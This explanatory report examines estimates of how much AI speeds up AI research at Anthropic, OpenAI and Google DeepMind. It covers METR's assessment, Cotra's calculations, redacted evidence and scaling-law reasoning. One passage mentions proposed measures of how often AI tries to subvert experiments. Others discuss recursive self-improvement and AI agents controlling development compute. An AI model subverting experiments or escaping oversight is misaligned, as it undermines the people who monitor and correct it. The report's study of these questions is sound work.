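Kwa concludes that researcher uplift at Anthropic from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, a co-author of the 2025 trial, finds a twofold uplift plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa infers too much from one measure. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is only about 2.5 times. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for Mythos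 Preview.

Rush's corrections are no better measured than Kwa's assumptions, and the two estimates mainly show how much the estimated speedup depends on code quality. Anthropic could narrow the range by sampling its old and new code, removing every unnecessary line, and asking the people who wrote the code which parts they would have written by hand.

### Whether the estimate fits Anthropic's own

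Anthropic wrote in the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the overall pace of its progress, and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. An uplift of 2.83 can be consistent with this because it measures only the researchers' contribution, and progress also depends on compute. With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.83 gives a progress multiplier of 1.77, and a multiplier of 2 would require an uplift of 3.5.

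Anthropic's statement is easier to reconcile with an uplift of 2.83 than Kwa's comparison suggests. The statement was about the overall pace of progress, and on Greenblatt's figures an uplift of 2.83 makes that pace only 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic also made the statement early in the second quarter. Code output in the previous quarter was 5.8 times the old level, which by the same steps gives an uplift of 2.4 and an overall pace 1.4 times as fast.

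Kwa doesn't find this reassuring, because research can speed up greatly before AI's contribution alone reaches the threshold. If Anthropic had eight times as much compute in two years and researcher uplift reached 3.5, research effort would be 5.1 times as large, but AI's own contribution would only just amount to a doubling. Progress would speed up by a smaller factor than research effort if good ideas had become harder to find.

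### What companies could record

Much of the uncertainty in Kwa's estimate comes from facts that Anthropic could look up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that would help show how far AI has automated research, whether this speeds up progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. About half concern oversight, such as how often AI tries to subvert an experiment and what it is allowed to do without approval. The table lists those most relevant to speed.

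| Proposed measure | What it could show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of people with AI, people without it, and AI alone | The speedup on set tasks | Trials by METR and other outside groups |
| Gains in compute efficiency | Algorithmic progress from all causes | Epoch AI's estimates for the industry |
| Staff surveys | How much people think AI helps, by team and task | Anthropic's polls |
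| Researchers' division of time | The elasticity σ, and time spent checking AI's work | OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' work, which leaves out people's hours |
| Division of compute among activities | How much goes to a company's own agents | Anthropic's figures, and outside estimates of spending |
| Compute's share of research spending | The relative weight of labour and compute | Outside estimates |

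A record of researchers' time would be especially useful. If Anthropic's researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, $\sigma$ is about 0.5 in Kwa's model, and if they spend 83%, it is about 2. The difference hardly affects today's estimate but would matter a lot if code output kept growing. A record from before AI would also replace the guess that coding used to take half their time. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. They rate this as moderately feasible because a company would have to address its employees' privacy. Compute's share of spending is easier to calculate because companies already keep the accounts, but that share also rises when a company simply buys more chips for training.

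Companies began to publish more of this information in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of agents, and the allocation of compute. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, under human supervision, as of August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes figures on code, experiments, and how often agents succeed. OpenAI cautions that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, and that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as these measures.

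The two companies' figures are hard to compare. Anthropic counts a coding session as successful only if Claude needed no corrections, whereas OpenAI also counts tasks where a person stepped in. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues expected differences like this and recommend standard methods, with outside organisations running some of the surveys. They also suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, since details of compute use could help competitors.

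Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has proposed a level of any of these measures at which it would limit its research. Choosing one would be hard, because automating the last activity that still needs people could speed up progress enormously while barely changing the figures.

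## Measured acceleration at Anthropic

Surveys, code counts and trials measure the work that goes into AI research. A more direct method measures the results. A company plots its models' capabilities over time, compares the recent slope with an earlier one, and tries to estimate how much of the change AI caused. The change in slope is the observed acceleration. Finding its cause is harder, because hiring, new training methods and larger training runs can also make the slope steeper.

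Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July 2026, which has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. That rate may be well above the earlier average. Second, the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research, and not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

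### How the index works

Anthropic tracks capabilities with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Indexes of this kind combine benchmarks of very different difficulty by fitting a curve such as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $P$ is the score that a model with capability $C$ gets on a benchmark of difficulty $D$, and $a$ describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise. If $a$ is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model 2 units stronger scores 88%, and one 4 units stronger scores 98%. The last ten percentage points therefore count as much as the 38 before them.

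The newest part of the scale is the least reliable because the strongest models get close to full marks on many benchmarks. Near full marks, a few faulty questions or a different assumed curve shape can change a model's estimated capability a lot. A different assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks can stretch the recent part of the scale relative to the older part, which changes the measured acceleration even though the test results are the same.

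### A jump or a steeper trend

Anthropic compared slopes in April 2026, when it assessed Mythos Preview. According to its later system card for Opus 4.7, the company's leading models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate. The slope up to Mythos Preview is about 1.85 times the earlier slope if the line bends in October 2025, and about 3.6 times if it bends at the release of Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview.

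A single model can't show that progress has permanently sped up. Mythos Preview was reportedly the first of a new class of models larger than Opus, and a larger model can score higher without better algorithms. Opus 4.7, the next release, was only about one point above the earlier trend line, which is within the margin of error. At that stage, a one-time jump explained the data as well as a steeper trend did.

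Later models strengthened the evidence for a lasting change. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its September system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a system card for a Haiku model. The figure rose to about 1.9 when METR added models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could still see a step at Mythos and no other change in pace.

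### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, included an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

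Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No measurement in this field is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

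Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. That compares the present pace with what it would be today without AI, while the policy's first condition compares the present pace with a past one. If Anthropic had also sped up for other reasons, it could be progressing at twice its old pace even though AI's contribution was well below a doubling.

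### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team was at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, and did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees would have done in that time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also provided measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and worked from records of their scores instead. It could place an unreleased model on the same timeline as the public ones by using the date when most employees got access to it.

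METR published its assessment on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table lists this judgement separately from the benchmark estimates because METR based it partly on evidence it could not publish.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 |
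| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks. According to Brinsa, changing that assumption alone can move the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The data therefore support some acceleration, but whether it is modest or close to a tripling depends on an unconfirmed assumption.

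METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing them with other developers' models could be misleading. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR is also concerned that Anthropic's models may have become overfitted to the benchmarks, meaning better at the tests than at the abilities they are meant to measure.

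### Other ways to draw the line

METR's main analysis compares the slopes of two straight lines. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart in several other ways. In one version, capabilities jump with Mythos and then rise 1.63 times as steeply as before, which fits the data quite well. In another, the slope changes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, because a new model needs time to affect research, and the ratio is 1.69. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

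METR's data count against a jump with no change in slope, but they fit a jump combined with a smaller change in slope. The difference matters for forecasts because a steeper slope continues for as long as its causes do, but if part of the gain came from moving to a larger class of model, Anthropic can repeat that part only by making another such move.

Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. The doubling time of METR's time horizons has fallen from seven months to four, which also suggests acceleration, by a factor of about 1.75. But that trend covers the whole industry and comes from similar kinds of task, so it provides little independent support. METR has also seen improvement on work that needs judgement, but nobody has rated such work for long enough to say whether the improvement has sped up.

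Benchmark developers also make new benchmarks to suit the models they want to test, and AI companies train their models with those benchmarks in mind. dprkay suggests that this may bias index scores towards straight lines, whatever the true path of capabilities. This bias could hide a gradual acceleration or make it look like a sudden bend.

### Separating AI from other causes

To find the cause of the acceleration, METR first looked for other inputs that had changed. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's training runs were already getting larger before October 2025, so the earlier trend already includes the effect of steady compute growth. Training compute could explain the steeper trend only if it had started growing faster.

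This leaves several other causes. A company can move compute between kinds of training without using more in total, and more experiment compute or more researchers would speed up algorithmic progress without help from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment named hiring as one of the main causes. Another researcher favoured an explanation that was unrelated to AI and that Anthropic redacted.

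Other interviewees pointed to AI. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. This is what one would expect if coding had been a bottleneck. This account doesn't show how many of the extra ideas were good, or how often the experiments then had to wait for chips.

METR judged that in late 2025, factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. EconoTimes notes that METR had no decisive evidence on this question and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is an informed guess by people who saw a lot of data, not a figure derived from a formula that others could check.

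If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. With Greenblatt's weights, that implies a progress multiplier of about 1.9 and a researcher uplift of about 3.3. One could instead count AI's contribution first, so that AI raises progress to 1.8 times the old rate and the other causes add the rest. The multiplier is then 2.2 and the uplift 4.2.

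A rival explanation for the bend is that Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer points out that the industry's best scores started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Most of that change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's showed no speedup until a year later, when their slope roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, and nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, which were not yet good enough to cause it.

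The figure of 1.4 for all developers fits with Anthropic partly catching up. Epoch AI also attributed the acceleration it found to reasoning models. The steady growth of total training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, because Anthropic could have spent a larger share of that compute on reasoning.

The timing fits less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the bend. The large gains would have had to come later, when the company used the method on a bigger scale. METR also saw how Anthropic divided its compute between different kinds of training, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. But METR thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, so reasoning may have started the acceleration and AI assistance later sustained it. If reasoning was the main cause, the slope should level off as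 Anthropic runs out of compute to move to that kind of training, whereas if AI assistance is the main cause, it should keep getting steeper as models improve.

METR says the true acceleration could be higher than estimated if AI is closer to automating research than the evidence suggests. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in autonomous work, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. The true acceleration could be lower if causes unrelated to AI are more important than METR thinks, or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

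### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say where information had been removed. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An estimate of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because that is what the progress multiplier describes. Outsiders have to infer it from benchmark scores, which also depend on training compute.

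The redactions matter even more for predicting future acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. The dispute over whether compute limits progress depends on whether such a bottleneck exists, but readers can't see METR's analysis. Someone who thinks that labour and experiments are needed in nearly fixed proportions therefore can't tell whether METR's evidence contradicts that view or doesn't test it.

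Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up their AI research. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

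Critics of the redactions disagree about how much they matter. Brinsa considers the lack of public evidence more important than the speedup, because outsiders may have less time to respond when models help build their successors. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the assessment was worth having despite them, and suggests that Congress should obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Giving Congress the full version would address McCandlish's concern about competitors better than publishing it would.

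METR's independence matters because readers have to rely on its judgement. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through the work, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities research, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. However, Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not trying to confirm one.

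### Cotra's backward calculation

The usual calculation estimates how much AI speeds up progress from how much it speeds up researchers. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, works in the other direction and asks how much AI must help researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. Let $g$ be the overall acceleration and $s$ the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. Algorithmic progress must then speed up by a factor of

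$$m = 1 + \frac{g-1}{s}$$

When $g$ is 2, this gives 2.5 if algorithms accounted for two-thirds of earlier progress and 3 if they accounted for half. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra then uses the Cobb-Douglas formula and gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so the required researcher uplift is $m^2$, or between 4 and 9. The table compares this with other assumptions.

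| Assumption about labour and compute | Uplift for 2x algorithmic progress | For 2.5x | For 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Greenblatt's weights | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Greenblatt's weights, elasticity 0.7 | 4.3 | 8 | 15 |
| Greenblatt's weights, elasticity 0.5 | 11 | Impossible | Impossible |

The last row provides a check on theories of bottlenecks. If labour and compute are strong complements, no amount of help for researchers can make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. An elasticity as low as 0.5 is therefore incompatible with the claim that AI alone has doubled Anthropic's overall pace. Anyone confident in that elasticity would have to conclude that other causes produced much of the acceleration.

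Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find, so the uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift may have to be about 10 after several months, though it could be substantially more or less.

The economists' growth model gives a rough test, assuming that algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year and doubles for each doubling of research effort. Suppose AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress for six months. The algorithms end up about 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise be, and research effort must rise by that factor on top of the original doubling. With Greenblatt's weights, the required uplift rises from 3.5 to about 9.6, close to Cotra's figure. But on Greenblatt's figures, doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast. After six months at that rate, the required uplift is about 24.

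An uplift of 24 would mean that Anthropic's researchers got almost a month's work done each day, which few people there would claim, so at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong. AI may have become the main cause of the acceleration only recently, as METR believes, or may account for less of it. Or ideas may be getting harder to find at a slower rate than the model assumes. Cotra's figure of 10 is reasonable if one of these is true, but the calculation doesn't show which.

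By the same reasoning, the progress multiplier can be larger than the observed acceleration. After six months at double the algorithmic pace, human researchers without AI would start from better algorithms with fewer easy improvements left, so they would progress at only about 58% of their old rate. The multiplier would then be about 3.5, although the observed pace of algorithmic improvement would only have doubled.

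Cotra's figure of 10 gets some support from Anthropic's staff. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October, staff answered by emoji and on average put the speedup from the company's best internal model at twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The corrections that lowered the spring survey's answer from 4 to between 1.25 and 1.8 would lower 12 to between 3.8 and 5.3. Anthropic had also estimated in April that doubling the overall rate of progress would take an uplift of about 40, and by that conversion an uplift of 12 makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. The poll result is therefore consistent with quite different theories of how researchers' speed affects progress, so its closeness to Cotra's figure is weak support.

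In an earlier step, Cotra treats a doubled slope on AECI as a doubled growth rate of effective compute. This assumes that each point on the index requires the same percentage increase in effective compute, and there is no direct test of that assumption. If points at the top of the scale require a smaller increase, perhaps because companies have learned to train for the benchmarks, broader capabilities have sped up by less than a factor of 2, and every later figure is too high. The error grows in later steps. With equal weights, an overall acceleration of 1.5 instead of 2 requires an uplift of only 3 to 4 before diminishing returns.

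### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic stated in its stock market listing documents in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already met it.

The condition about causes is easier to meet because it requires only that AI be a plausible explanation. METR's guess of 80% is well above that, even though AI's own contribution, a factor of about 1.7, falls short of a doubling. The public evidence leaves the odds of meeting the condition about speed near even, since METR's best estimate is right at the threshold and its range extends well to both sides. Two details of the policy's wording make the speed condition harder to meet. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, but METR compared the present pace with Anthropic's average over 19 months. The policy also covers capabilities overall, while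 METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks.

However, the condition is also met if Anthropic expects a doubling. A company that tells investors it may be about to meet the threshold can hardly deny that it expects to. On that reading, Cotra is probably right, and the exact slope matters less than what Anthropic's leaders believe about the next few months.

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and in April he guessed for Redwood Research that researchers at Anthropic were working as if they were 1.55 times as fast. METR's central estimates imply about 1.7 for progress and more than 3 for researcher uplift, so his forecast looks much too low. But if the overall acceleration was 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution was about 1.3, at the top of his range. The public benchmark data alone don't rule that out. The case that he was badly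 wrong rests mainly on METR's overall judgement, which relies on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

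## Measured acceleration at other developers

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also published measurements of their own progress. Google DeepMind found no significant change in pace, while one of OpenAI's measures has been improving about seven times faster than before. The table compares these results with METR's estimate for Anthropic and with the best scores from across the industry.

| Developer | Measure | Recent pace relative to earlier pace | When the faster pace began |
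|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal capability index | No significant change | – |
| OpenAI | Pretraining loss on its own code | 7.1 | February 2026 |
| Anthropic | AECI | 1.9 | October 2025 |
| All developers | Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 | April 2024 |

The ratios come from different scales and baselines, so they don't show which company has sped up most.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

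Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of Google's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

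The 88% figure gives little information about speed. If the other 12% of changes took people no time and the 88% took as long as before, coding would go only 1.14 times as fast. If AI also halved the human time on the 88%, coding would go 2.3 times as fast.

An index could also look steady despite a recent change. Epoch AI's index gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The industry's best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so four months at double that pace would add less than 5 extra points, which is less than the width of that one model's interval. Google's own index may be more precise, but a developer generally needs several models to tell a new trend from noise.

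Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, seemed to say something different, telling the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains that the term here means AI helping researchers to design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the AI improves itself without people, which the term can also suggest.

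The two statements are compatible if research is getting harder. If people without AI would now progress at 0.7 times their old rate, and AI multiplies that rate by 1.4, the company progresses at 0.98 times its old rate, even though AI is a major factor in every new model.

Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with speeding up the release schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but they offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they aren't successive steps in capability. Epoch AI adjusts for release frequency in some of its tests because frequent releases can be mistaken for faster progress.

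Google's research probably did not speed up sharply between the report and the interview, since the company must have done much of the work on all four models before or around the time of the report. The report is the better evidence on pace because it rests on a measurement, whereas the published accounts of the interview give no figure for AI's contribution. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) does report that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models. The CSET workshop had proposed almost exactly this as a sign of how far companies trust AI's judgement, but we would need to know how much of the compute the agents control to learn much from it.

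### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting "base model" predicts text that it hasn't seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51. Perplexity is $e^L$, which is 2 for the first model and 1.67 for the second. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

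In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the loss of the company's base models on its own code. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff who considered this code their best test because they knew it had never been published, so a model couldn't have memorised it. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

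Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a breakpoint in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, which is more than it would fall in four years at the old rate. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

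### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

The result is surprising because loss normally gets harder to reduce. Researchers have found that it follows a curve such as

$$L = E + kC^{-a}$$

where $C$ is the effective compute used for pretraining, $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute (because no model can predict text perfectly), and $k$ and $a$ are constants. Suppose that 0.40 of a model's loss is avoidable and $a$ is 0.05. The first tenfold increase in effective compute removes 0.044, the second 0.039 and the third 0.035. If effective compute grows by the same factor each year, the loss therefore falls by less each year.

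On this curve, the loss can fall seven times as fast only if the logarithm of effective compute grows at least seven times as fast. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models used to grow threefold a year, it would now have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year, which is hard to believe. If it used to grow by only 30% a year, it would now have to grow about sixfold, which is quite possible. So the ratio of seven probably reflects slow progress before 2026 as much as fast progress since.

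OpenAI's figures fit this reading. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, so part of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached. Over the whole record, the loss fell by roughly 0.045 a year, and the recent pace is about three and a half times that average.

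OpenAI's algorithms may have kept improving during the flat period. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A company that reaches the same loss with less compute has made algorithmic progress, but a chart of loss against time doesn't show it.

The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the new tokens held 10% more text on average, an equally good model's loss per token would be about 10% higher, because each token would be harder to predict. This would hide some of the earlier progress and make the ratio of seven too high. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of some kind. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes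 that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

### Whether AI caused the faster fall

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues that the drop could have happened without help from AI. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once the company fixed its pretraining problems, it could use the accumulated improvements and chips all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, close to the breakpoint, as the result of two years of research. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would also have been long enough for a larger training run, since outsiders estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months.

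gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. Epoch AI had expected something similar on the compute side. It predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI was bringing large new clusters of chips into use.

Better training data is another possible cause. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of publicly known methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on loss, because loss on one text isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different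 data. OpenAI could likewise lower its loss on code by training on more or better code, even if its models improved less at other things.

AI may have produced some of that data, but this wouldn't necessarily raise the progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland's imaginary company without AI researchers may still use models to generate synthetic data. Only the part of the gain that came from AI choosing, designing or programming the new data methods would count.

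AI assistance alone could hardly explain a sevenfold change. Under Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute, researchers would have to work about 34 times as fast, even if all the earlier progress came from algorithms. A smaller contribution is plausible, since coding agents were improving quickly at the time and may have helped OpenAI fix its pretraining problems. But OpenAI expects the biggest effect to come in the future. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027.

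If OpenAI is using up a backlog, the loss should soon fall more slowly, whereas if AI is the main cause, the fast pace should last or increase as the models get better. OpenAI's unreleased model has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2, but this fits both explanations because a backlog could take several training runs to use up.

OpenAI could help by publishing the training compute behind each base model. Suppose the loss of a new model implies 20 times the effective compute of an old one. Better algorithms and data account for a factor of 2 if the company used 10 times as much actual compute, but a factor of 10 if it used only twice as much. Outsiders could then measure algorithmic progress, though they would still need to know how much of it came from AI.

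### Loss and overall capability

A model's abilities also depend on training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. The loss falls over time at both companies, but differences in test text and tokens make the levels hard to compare.

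The difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 shows how much reinforcement learning can matter. Lorica reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the industry's recent pace. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, and might now overestimate how much its overall progress has accelerated.

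The capability indexes don't show a matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis that METR researchers published in a note on December 5. They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens. If so, a base model could improve a lot without its final scores rising as much, and a model with an ordinary base could score well by reasoning effectively. METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research reports.

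### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested whether progress in AI capabilities had sped up on four measures: its own index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. To test each curve on results not used to fit it, Epoch AI fitted it to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, added one more result to the data and repeated the process.

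On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line predicted WeirdML best. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training models for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

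Several steepening curves fit the data nearly as well as the two straight lines, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate. Two straight lines suggest that progress sped up once, when developers adopted a new training method, while a steepening curve suggests that it is still speeding up.

The estimated size and date of the change also depend on how one fits the trend lines. Epoch AI compared types of model and found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, a ratio of 2.3. When Epoch AI instead looked for when the overall trend changed slope, it found a 90% acceleration in April 2024. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gives an acceleration of only 40%, in October 2024.

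The April date comes five months before the first reasoning models, but it may be a side effect of the method rather than a sign of some other cause. The fit requires the two lines to meet, so it cannot represent a sudden jump. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a jump of about 3.3 points in September would make the lines cross in April.

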